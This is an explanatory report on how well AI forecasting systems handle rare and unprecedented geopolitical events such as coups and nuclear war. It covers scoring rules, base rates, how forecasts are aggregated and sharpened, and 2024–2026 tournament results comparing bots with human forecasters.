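# Reliability of AI Forecasts for Rare and Unprecedented Geopolitical Events

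## What a probability forecast is and which crises are hard to forecast

A probability forecast is a forecaster's estimate, between 0% and 100%, of how likely an event is to happen. People have made such forecasts about world politics for decades. AI forecasters now make them too. These are language models, usually with search tools and several runs combined. On ordinary questions about elections, prices or ceasefires, the best of these systems do about as well as the best people. Wars, coups, the seizure of a leader and the use of nuclear weapons are harder to forecast because they are rare, some have never happened, and forecasters seldom learn from them how accurate their probabilities were.

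A forecaster might say there is a 3% chance that Indian and Chinese soldiers will exchange fire within the next 90 days. This is a claim that, among a hundred cases with equally strong grounds for worry, about three should end in shooting.

If one forecaster gives a 3% chance of shooting within 90 days and a colleague gives 10%, a quiet 90 days favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 97/90, or about 1.08. Shooting would favour the colleague by 10/3, or about 3.3. That would be some evidence against the 3% forecast but would hardly refute it, since things with a 3% chance do happen. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. It would take about forty independent questions of this kind, all ending quietly, before the record favoured 3% over 10% by twenty to one.

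The probability is also hard to interpret without its time window. If the chance is 3% in each of four successive 90-day periods, the chance of at least one exchange of fire is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to nuclear war. If the chance is 1% each year and the years are independent, the chance over a century is 63.4%. People who mistakenly add or average the yearly chances get 100% or 1%, respectively.

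### Settling the question

To resolve a question is to settle it as yes or no, using criteria its author wrote beforehand. Starting in October 2024, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open ran a real version of the India–China question, titled *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces*. Its criteria required at least one death, and both the clash and the death had to occur within the question's period. The 181 forecasters ended at a probability of 6%, and the question closed as "No" on 1 January 2026.

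Small differences in a question's wording can change the answer. When Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other in the Himalayas in 2020, they fought with clubs and stones, so a question about deaths would have resolved yes while one about exchanging fire would have resolved no. Good Judgment Open's 2025 question on Taiwan and China required two deaths, excluded cyberattacks on their own, and specified whose accusation would count if it was unclear whether the people in a clash belonged to a state's forces. Tetlock and colleagues call the standard for such wording a clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer the question without asking what it means.

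### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened per year, country or case. The past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. There is a good deal of data on coups. The political scientists Powell and Thyne keep a list of illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat a government, and count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. An analysis of that list, *coups and regimes*, finds 491 attempts since 1950 in over 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about 4 per 100 country-years. Half the attempts succeeded.

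Bolivia alone accounts for 23 of the coup attempts, or roughly 30% a year over three-quarters of a century. The base rate for a coup attempt there next year is 4% or 30%, depending on the reference class, and the data don't determine which class is right. The base rate also depends on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 880 realized and attempted coups since 1945, far more than its five extra years of coverage could explain.

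The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of countries. Uppsala University's conflict data programme, *UCDP* (2026), recorded two conflicts between states in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most in a series that goes back to 1946. A base rate from 2025 is therefore four times one from 2023. Shawn Davies, an analyst there, sees signs of a change in the global security order. If he is right, this is a distribution shift, a change in the world that makes past cases a poor guide to new ones. But three annual counts provide little evidence of whether the increase is lasting or temporary.

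### Calibration, discrimination and the two scores

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 200 events, about ten should happen. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* tested a crowd in this way, checking whether about a fifth of the outcomes the crowd had put at 20% occurred. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured both on over 1,500 forecasts that intelligence analysts wrote over about six years, and found both high.

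A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose that ten of a hundred questions resolve yes. Someone who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone else gives 40% to twenty questions, of which eight resolve yes, and 2.5% to the remaining eighty, of which two resolve yes. These forecasts are also calibrated, and they help a reader see which events are more likely.

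Two scoring rules turn such records into a single figure. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (f − o)², with o equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and as Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, note, an uninformed 50% always earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add the squared gap for the "no" side as well, which doubles every figure.) The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is zero at best and negative otherwise. On the hundred questions above, the scores come out like this:

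| Forecasts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.250 | −0.69 |
| 0% on every question | 0.100 | minus infinity |
| 10% on every question | 0.090 | −0.33 |
| 40% on twenty, 2.5% on eighty | 0.068 | −0.23 |

The 0% row shows the extreme case of a status quo forecast, a forecast that things will stay as they are. This forecast missed all ten events, but its Brier score is close to that of the calibrated 10% forecast.

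*How to measure metacognition* sets out a standard breakdown of the Brier score into the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration error, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. For the last row, these terms are 0.09, 0 and 0.0225, which gives a score of 0.0675. Statisticians call the third term "resolution", but this report calls that skill "discrimination" and uses "resolution" to mean the settling of a question.

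Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting an honest belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reviews this property. For the Brier score, if a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p.

The two rules treat small probabilities differently. If Indian and Chinese soldiers do exchange fire, a forecast of 3% gets a Brier score of 0.941 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.998, which is barely worse. Their log scores are −3.5 and −6.9, and a forecast of zero gets minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the log score to anyone who cares about distinguishing very low from extremely low probabilities. For earthquake forecasts, *Ranking earthquake forecasts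 using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the log score where a forecast triggers an alarm and overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence does less harm.

### From expert surveys to AI forecasters

The practice of scoring political forecasts owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about fundamentals, and he began to collect predictions that he could later check against events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*. The study found that experts struggled to beat outsiders from other fields and had trouble beating simple base rates on matters such as leader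 turnover. Harford repeats the popular summary that the specialists barely beat dart-throwing chimps. Tetlock and colleagues reject the reading that experts did no better than chance.

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete on more than 500 forecasting questions. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* how their team, the Good Judgment Project, won each year by recruiting thousands of volunteers, training them in probability and combining their forecasts in better ways. Each year the project also moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, whose members it called superforecasters, a name now generally used for people with top tournament records. They stayed accurate year after year, across hundreds of questions, although some experts had expected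 their luck to run out.

Language models forecast poorly at first. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, ran a backtest, which tests a forecaster on past events using only information from before they happened. They sorted news articles by date to prevent leakage, which is knowledge of the outcome reaching the forecaster. The models were far less accurate than human experts. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a live three-month tournament and could not statistically distinguish its accuracy from that of answering 50% to every question. Months later, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that gave a model search results and combined its predictions, and its accuracy came near that of a human crowd. Superforecasters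 still beat the best model in Karger and colleagues' first results, but by July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems.

### Three kinds of hard event

**Rare but recurring events** include coups and new civil wars. They happen somewhere in most years, so a base rate exists, but any one country has too few cases to estimate it precisely. Over twenty years, a country with a true coup-attempt risk of 2% a year would have 0.4 attempts on average, and one with a risk of 6% would have 1.2. Either could easily have none, or one. Pooling countries gives more cases but mixes unlike places, and narrowing the reference class can give absurd answers. In *coups and regimes*, Venezuela has thirteen attempts and no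 successes, but it would be foolish to give a fourteenth attempt a 0% chance of success.

**Events without precedent** have no past cases. No two nuclear states have ever fought a nuclear war, and nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in 1945, when only one side had them. Mellers and colleagues also list war with North Korea and a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenceless as risks with no reference class. They note the counterargument that every event is unique in some respect, so whether it has a reference class depends on how one defines the class. A forecaster can group a nuclear war with great-power crises, wars between neighbours, or failures of complicated safety systems. But these classes lead to very different probabilities, and there has been no nuclear war between nuclear states to check them against.

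**Surprise decisions** are choices that a few people make in secret, such as an order to invade or to seize a foreign leader. There may be many past cases, but no outward sign separates the current case from the others. Suppose that fifty crises look alike from outside, with the same troop movements and threats, and that in two of them a leader has already decided to attack. An outsider can do no better than forecast 4% for each crisis. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they are still 4% on the eve of both attacks. Intelligence analysts routinely face this problem. Writing in Policy Options, Mandel gives the example of a judgment that it was "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months.

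A crisis can belong to more than one of these kinds. Coups recur, but plotters hide them. The Cline Center lists 281 coup conspiracies separately from coup attempts, and that list can include only plots that became known. A first nuclear strike by one nuclear state on another would be unprecedented and would probably begin as a secret decision.

### Whether ordinary skill carries over

The tournaments that made superforecasters famous could not show whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to coups, nuclear war and decisions taken in secret, because their designers deliberately avoided such questions. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that IARPA wanted questions whose answers lay between 10% and 90%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a typical example, which asked whether a violent incident in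 the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow was considered too easy, since virtually everyone would get it right.

Tetlock and colleagues were replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and co-authors, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way of assessing extreme risks. They conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". But neither side knew how rare an event has to be before the benefit disappears, and nobody had tested it. Tetlock and colleagues also objected that critics cannot do without probabilities, because no government can prepare for every conceivable catastrophe, and choosing which to take seriously involves judging how likely each one is.

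A long-range study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues offers a little direct evidence on slow, uncommon changes. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. The study excluded variables with a base rate of change below 5% over 25 years. In 1997 Tetlock also asked some forecasters for the chance of nuclear war over the next 50 and 100 years, and the 100-year forecasts resolve in 2097.

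## How an AI forecaster arrives at a small probability

An AI forecaster uses a language model to read the question, search for news, look for past cases and reason its way to a probability. The model usually does this several times, and a program combines the answers and adjusts the result. Developers choose these steps because they improve the average score on ordinary questions. But the same steps can turn a 2% chance into 0.4% or 5% while hardly changing the average score.

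Three systems from 2026 show the usual design. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for bots and enters dozens of its own, which use the same prompt with different models. Cassi is a commercial system near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) introduces the third, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF).

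Suppose the true chance of a coup in some country within 90 days is 2%, where "true" means the best forecast anyone could make from everything published so far. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get this number wrong. A system can fail to find the evidence, or it can find the evidence and report the wrong probability.

### Reading the question and searching for news

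The model first has to identify what would count as a yes. In a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, Metaculus lists a common failure in which a bot mistakes an open question for a resolved one and submits a near-certain forecast. On the coup question, a single article about an earlier coup could move the forecast from 2% to 98%.

The forecaster then searches for information. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Cassi breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them, and filters the results for relevance and recency. BLF takes one action at a time, for at most ten steps. After each search, the model rewrites a short summary that includes a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and open questions.

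Murphy includes the record of one such run, on whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecast started at 50%. It fell to 5% after the first search, because the model estimated that fewer than 1% of renaming attempts succeed. It rose to 65% when the model found the US president's executive order and a change on Google Maps. It stayed there through seven steps of searching that found nothing useful, then dropped to 28% at the end, when the model took into account that WorldAtlas uses fixed images that someone has to redraw. Four other runs did not account for this. The five forecasts averaged 57%, and WorldAtlas did not show the name by the deadline.

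In that run, the forecast stayed at the base rate for one step. A 2% estimate of coup risk can shift in the same way, because a search for coup plots returns articles by people worried about them, and several may repeat one rumour. If the rumour doubles the odds, 2% should become about 4%. If the model treats five articles about it as five separate pieces of evidence, it doubles the odds five times and reaches about 40%. Murphy found signs of this overcounting when testing a version of BLF that applied Bayes' rule explicitly, with a model rating how typical each search result would be of a "yes" world and a "no" world. The best variant gave each result about a third of the weight its ratings implied, and it still forecast worse than ordinary BLF.

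Systems can't avoid the problem by searching less. *Automated Oracle*, accelxr's survey of forecasting systems, reports that on live market questions the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. The score without search is worse than answering 50% every time.

### Base rates and the status quo

Some systems give the model a base rate. For questions built from data series, BLF can supply the share of earlier questions of the same type that resolved yes. For questions about whether conflict events in a country will exceed ten times their recent average, that share is 0.00. Murphy's test set had twenty such questions, and all resolved no. But if each had a 2% chance of resolving yes, all twenty would still resolve no about two times in three. A common way to avoid a zero estimate, which Murphy uses for a set of temperature questions, is to add one imaginary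 yes and one imaginary no to the record. With twenty questions that all resolved no, this gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The estimate is therefore zero or 4.5% depending on the formula, and the record isn't enough to establish whether 2% is right.

It isn't clear how much explicit base rates help. Metaculus reported that among the prize-winning bots of autumn 2025, those whose makers calculated base rates rigorously tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. In its spring 2026 survey, the correlation was 0.02.

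The model then reasons from the evidence to a probability. Metaculus's standard prompt has it write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that ends in no, and a scenario that ends in yes. The prompt also includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

This advice is good on average. Of the 200 market questions in Murphy's test, 12% resolved yes, and of the 113 in a 2025 Metaculus tournament, 22% did. Language models have often given yes too high a probability. In a 2024 experiment that accelxr describes, models gave an average probability of 57% to questions of which 45% resolved yes. Suppose a model gives 20% when the right probability is 12%, and the instruction lowers its forecast to 12%. The expected Brier score improves by 0.08², or 0.0064. Suppose the instruction also lowers the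 model's forecast of a coup from 2%, which is right, to 1%. That worsens the expected score by 0.01², or 0.0001. In the average score a developer watches, it would take 64 such errors to cancel one such improvement, even though each error halves the stated risk of a coup.

The instruction to give "extra" weight to the status quo makes a model double-count if it has already looked up the base rate. A base rate of 2% means that nothing happened in 98 of 100 similar periods, so a model that starts from 2% and then leans towards no change counts those 98 periods twice. The instruction suits a model that has started from vivid news and left out the base rate, as in the WorldAtlas run.

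It is hard to say how large the effect is at 2%. Writing out a scenario for a coup may push the model the other way. accelxr cites an experiment in which none of 38 prompts, tested on 100 questions, significantly improved accuracy over a minimal one. This suggests that wording matters less than one might think, but the experiment measured average accuracy and, by the arithmetic above, would not have detected a halving of every small probability. The answer format also matters a little, because the prompt's template, "ZZ%", encourages whole numbers, and going from 2% to 1% halves the forecast.

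### Combining several runs

A single run gives an unreliable forecast. In BLF without its running summary, forecasts from separate runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same market question had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With the summary, it was three points. The three-point figure is an average over all market questions, and the spread is probably smaller for forecasts near zero, but three points is still larger than a 2% risk itself. Most developers therefore run the model several times, or run several models, and combine the answers.

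Suppose three runs on the coup question give 1%, 2% and 6%. The median is 2%, and the mean is 3%. BLF's main configuration averages the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1/99, 2/98 and 6/94. The cube root of their product is 0.0236, which corresponds to a probability of 2.3%.

The method of combining runs matters more when one run's forecast differs sharply from the others. If two runs give 1% and 2%, and a third gives 30% after finding a credible report of troops moving on the capital, the median is 2%, the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.3%, and the mean is 11%. A crash can produce similar results when nothing has happened. If four runs give 2% and a fifth crashes, which BLF counts as a forecast of 50%, the median is again 2%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 4.3%, and the mean is 11.6%. Each method therefore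 gives nearly the same result for a warning as for a crash. Metaculus uses the median when it combines bots into teams, which protects against crashes and hallucinations but also discards a lone warning.

Cassi has another language model read the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and write the final one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that Cassi still used this design, with refinements, as of July 2026. In principle, a model that reads the reasoning could tell whether a forecast was based on troop movements or resulted from a software fault. Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary tests and found it did worse than a plain average of the forecasts.

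The mean of several forecasts never has a worse Brier or log score than the forecasts have on average. The improvement equals the amount by which the forecasts disagree, so averaging doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

### Why the models agree

Models from different companies learn from much the same text, and their search tools return much the same news. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared five models on the 113 Metaculus questions and found that the forecasts of the leading ones clustered tightly. They tried every permitted way of dividing five runs among these models. The best combination used two runs of a model they had trained for forecasting and one each of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points on a scale where 100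 is perfect, since each could stand in for the other. Grok 4 was only third best alone, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more from the rest.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. By the standard formula, k forecasters whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (the paper gives 1.3), and a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.3.

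This figure probably overstates how much the models share a bias. If error means the gap between forecast and outcome, two perfect forecasters who both said 2% before a coup would have identical errors of 98 points. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from bad luck that no model could have avoided. The experiment by Aitchison and colleagues also can't separate the effects of shared training from those of shared news, because they gathered the evidence for each question beforehand and put it into fixed prompts.

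If plotters have kept their secret, no article mentions the plot, so five models that agree on a 2% probability are all missing the same evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to improve a group's forecasts. Discussion between models improved accuracy when the models were different but not when they were copies of one model, and giving each model its own portion of the evidence kept them from herding. Neither method can supply evidence that nobody has published.

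### Sharpening the result

Many developers apply a final correction that moves the combined forecast away from 50%. They usually use Platt scaling, which replaces the log odds, L, with aL + b, where a and b are chosen to fit questions that have already resolved. When b is zero, this raises the odds to the power a. Developers make the correction because earlier models' forecasts were too close to 50%. In Halawi and colleagues' tests, as accelxr recounts, the models rarely gave probabilities below 10% or above 90%, even when the evidence was strong. Metaculus found that Platt scaling would have improved its bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in the first half of 2025.

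With a equal to 1.5, the three runs on the coup question come out as follows:

| Way of combining 1%, 2% and 6% | Combined | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Mean | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The correction lowers the forecast from about 2.3% (odds of 42 to 1 against) to about 0.36% (276 to 1 against), which is below the forecast from any single run. It reduces smaller probabilities by a larger proportion: 40% becomes 35%, 20% becomes 11%, and 10% becomes 3.6%.

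A combined forecast should be lower than every individual run if the runs had different reasons for their estimates. Suppose three runs each started from a base rate of 10% and came down to 2%, each because of a separate reassuring fact. A forecaster who knew all three facts should say about 0.07%. If all three runs relied on the same reassuring article, the combined forecast should stay at 2%. With models as alike as those above, shared evidence must be the more common case.

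Developers fit a and b to whatever questions have resolved, then apply them to every forecast from 1% to 99%. If a model says 30% out of caution where 20% is right, but also says 2% where 2% is right, a slope that corrects the 30% forecasts will make the 2% forecasts too low. Developers could seldom detect this error from the data. Among 200 forecasts near 2.3%, about 4.6 events should happen if the unsharpened figure is right, and 0.7 if the sharpened one is. Few systems have 200 resolved questions of that kind, and with fewer, the two cases are hard to distinguish.

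Newer models may not need the correction. Murphy found no clear overall gain from it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that sharpened their forecasts scored somewhat lower than the others, with a correlation of −0.30. That result isn't statistically significant after adjusting for the 33 features Metaculus tested, but it doesn't support sharpening forecasts routinely.

### Caps

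A cap works in the opposite direction by keeping forecasts between a floor and a matching ceiling. Aitchison and colleagues set the floor at 5%. BLF has two caps, one in the prompt, which instructs the model to stay between 5% and 95%, and one in the program that receives the answer, which allows 2% to 98%. A model that follows the prompt must therefore report a 2% risk as at least 5%, although later calibration may change the number.

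Caps on extreme forecasts limit the damage from blunders. Under the log score, lowering a forecast from 2% to 0.1% gains 0.019 if the event doesn't happen and loses 3.0 if it does. Offsetting one such loss takes 156 questions where the event doesn't happen, so a bot that misreads one question in a hundred will score worse with the lower forecasts. In autumn 2025, capping separated the better prize winners from the worse ones more clearly than any other feature (a correlation of 0.48), and Metaculus explains this in much the same way. By spring 2026 the relationship had vanished (−0.03). The bots may have been making fewer blunders by then, or the first result may have been luck.

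In the worked example, a 1% floor raises the sharpened forecast from 0.4% to 1%, and a 2% floor happens to restore the correct answer. If the true chance is 2%, the sharpened forecast loses 0.018 in expected log score compared with an honest one. The loss is 0.004 with the 1% floor and 0.012 with a 5% floor, so even the 5% floor loses less here than sharpening without a floor.

If an AI forecaster has a minimum probability, it gives every event less likely than that the same number. With a minimum of 2%, a coup in a stable democracy and a coup in a country with a mutinous army may both get 2%, though the second might be a hundred times as likely. Readers then can't tell which of the unlikely events is most likely. The minimum also inflates the total number of events forecast. Across 1,000 questions with a true chance of 0.01% each, the forecaster predicts 20 events, when most likely none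 will happen.

### Market prices as an input

For many questions, a system can also look at a prediction market, an exchange where a contract pays one dollar if an event happens. A price of 6 cents suggests a probability of 6%. BLF puts the price into the prompt as a starting point. Cassi makes its own forecast first, and if the price differs significantly from it, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This review improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. Systems have reason to give the price weight, because *The copier line* finds that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench has demonstrably beaten the price it was shown.

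Low market prices are less trustworthy than others because bettors have long tended to overpay for long shots, which makes unlikely events look likelier than they are. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured this on 353 million Kalshi and Polymarket trades by fitting the same kind of slope that Platt scaling uses. A slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%. For political contracts, the average slope was 1.45 on Polymarket, and on Kalshi it was 1.73 for trades made more than a month before the contract ended. With a slope of 1.73, a political contract priced at 10 cents corresponds to a chance of about 2%, ignoring any general tilt towards yes or no.

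These slopes also come closest to justifying an exponent of 1.5, but they describe the prices of political contracts, not AI forecasts. Prices of weather contracts in their last two days erred in the opposite direction, with slopes below 1. Le left out all trades below 5 cents, so even for politics the slope is not direct evidence about a contract at 2 cents.

Market prices are likely to be more distorted for very unlikely events. Kalshi's contracts can't trade below 1 cent, so no price can represent a chance of one in a thousand. Traders also earn little by correcting a small overpricing. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, and its contract costs 3 cents. A trader who bets against it puts up 97 cents to get back 99 on average, a return of about 2%. If a savings account pays 4%, traders have little reason to make that bet, and the price can stay at three times the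 true chance.

An AI forecaster that starts from such a price inherits the error unless a later step in the pipeline corrects it. Sharpening might correct it, but might also overcorrect if the model has already discounted the long shot. A review like Cassi's may not help either. A rule that looks for large gaps in percentage points would pass a forecast of 2% against a price of 6%, even though the price is three times the forecast.

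### Training on resolved outcomes

Developers can also train the model itself on questions that have resolved, usually with a type of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, a program scores each answer against the outcome, and training makes the reasoning behind the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open model in this way on 7,076 questions from the news, 27% of which had resolved yes. They compared five strictly proper rewards. With the Brier score as the reward, the model's own Brier score on new questions fell from 0.186 to 0.165. With the log score it fell about as far, and the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened shrank from 11 percentage points to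 4. Another reward, which gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, did slightly worse than the log score on both measures. The main comparison used one training run per reward, so the small differences may be due to chance. It is also weak evidence about a 2% risk, because the researchers checked calibration in bands ten percentage points wide, which group forecasts of 2% and 8% together.

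Rare events add very little to this kind of training. Suppose the model's forecasts vary between 2% and 0.5% for an event whose true chance is 2%. Under the Brier reward, the 2% forecast scores better by an average of 0.000225 (0.015²). If the forecasts vary between 40% and 20% and the true chance is 40%, the correct forecast scores better by an average of 0.04 (0.2²), a training signal about 178 times as strong. Under the log score the ratio is only about 8, which is a good reason to prefer it for training on rare events. Turtel and colleagues weakened that advantage somewhat by limiting all probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9% to prevent infinite penalties.

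Under either reward, single outcomes are misleading. An event with a 2% chance fails to happen in about 49 cases out of 50, and in each of those cases the training rewards a forecast of 0.5% more than a forecast of 2%. Only the remaining case rewards 2% more, and a training set with fifty such questions has a 36% chance of containing no event that happened.

Standard GRPO makes matters much worse by dividing each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the probability that the model learns to report. Their formula divides the chance of each outcome by the spread of scores under that outcome. When a model's answers vary slightly around 2%, their scores are about 49 times as spread out if the event happens as if it doesn't. The division therefore cuts the relative weight of the event happening by a factor of about 49, and training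 pulls a model that correctly says 2% towards 0.04%. In an earlier experiment that accelxr describes, standard GRPO drove 39% of forecasts to 0% or 100%. Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both leave the division out. When Ye and colleagues restored it as a test, the probabilities got worse, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. A developer who checked only the share of correct picks would not have noticed the problem.

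In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) used the current prices of 512 heavily traded markets as the training target instead of single outcomes. Training on single outcomes can reward bad forecasts. Whenever a die lands on six, for example, a model that wildly overestimated the chance of a six is rewarded more than one that correctly gave it one in six. With prices as the target, a very small model came closer to them than the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 did. Every question gives the model a probability to learn from, even if the event never happens. But the model also learns any distortion in the prices, so if an event with a 2% chance trades at 5 cents, it learns to predict 5%.

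## What tournament scores show about AI forecasters, and why they barely register rare events

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters matched the best human forecasters during 2026 on the kinds of questions tournaments use, but that researchers don't yet know how this skill declines on other kinds. Tournament scores are weak evidence of how well AI forecasts wars and coups, because few such questions resolve yes and a forecaster can answer 0% to all of them and lose almost nothing on the Brier score.

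### Ten professionals against ten bots

FutureEval, a series that Metaculus has run since 2024, compares people and bots on the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions and had ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answer 99 of them. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so that no bot was chosen because of luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, it took each team's median forecast.

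On such questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. Zero means a draw, and a negative number means the Pros did better. The first five results below come from Metaculus, and the sixth comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
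| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 0.3% less. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such tournaments. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, and the interval for spring includes a Pro lead of almost five points.

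Only a select group of bots matched the Pros. In summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12 points, and four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Forecasting questions about wars and coups usually have yes-or-no answers. In spring, the bot team trailed the Pros by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions but led by 3.5 points on 21 questions that asked for a number. Metaculus warns that these samples are small.

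### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete individually. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A month earlier, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likens such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof that AI equals human forecasters, despite working with Preseen, a company that enters an AI forecaster in the Cup.

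De Neufville attributes the bots' success to speed and thoroughness. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board for one question, and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans for another. In both cases, someone had published useful evidence, and the difficulty was finding and reading it. Speed and thoroughness should also help with crises preceded by many published documents, but much less with an attack that a few people are planning in secret.

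Each ForecastBench round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The rest are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, tested whether superforecasters were still more accurate than the leading AI systems. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, the top system, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so the test could not rule out equal accuracy for any of them. Cassi also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

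Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems answered later ones. To compare them, the benchmark subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's on each market question. *The copier line* shows this calculation for the superforecasters. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score on newer questions was −0.0220, which put it ahead by 0.0047.

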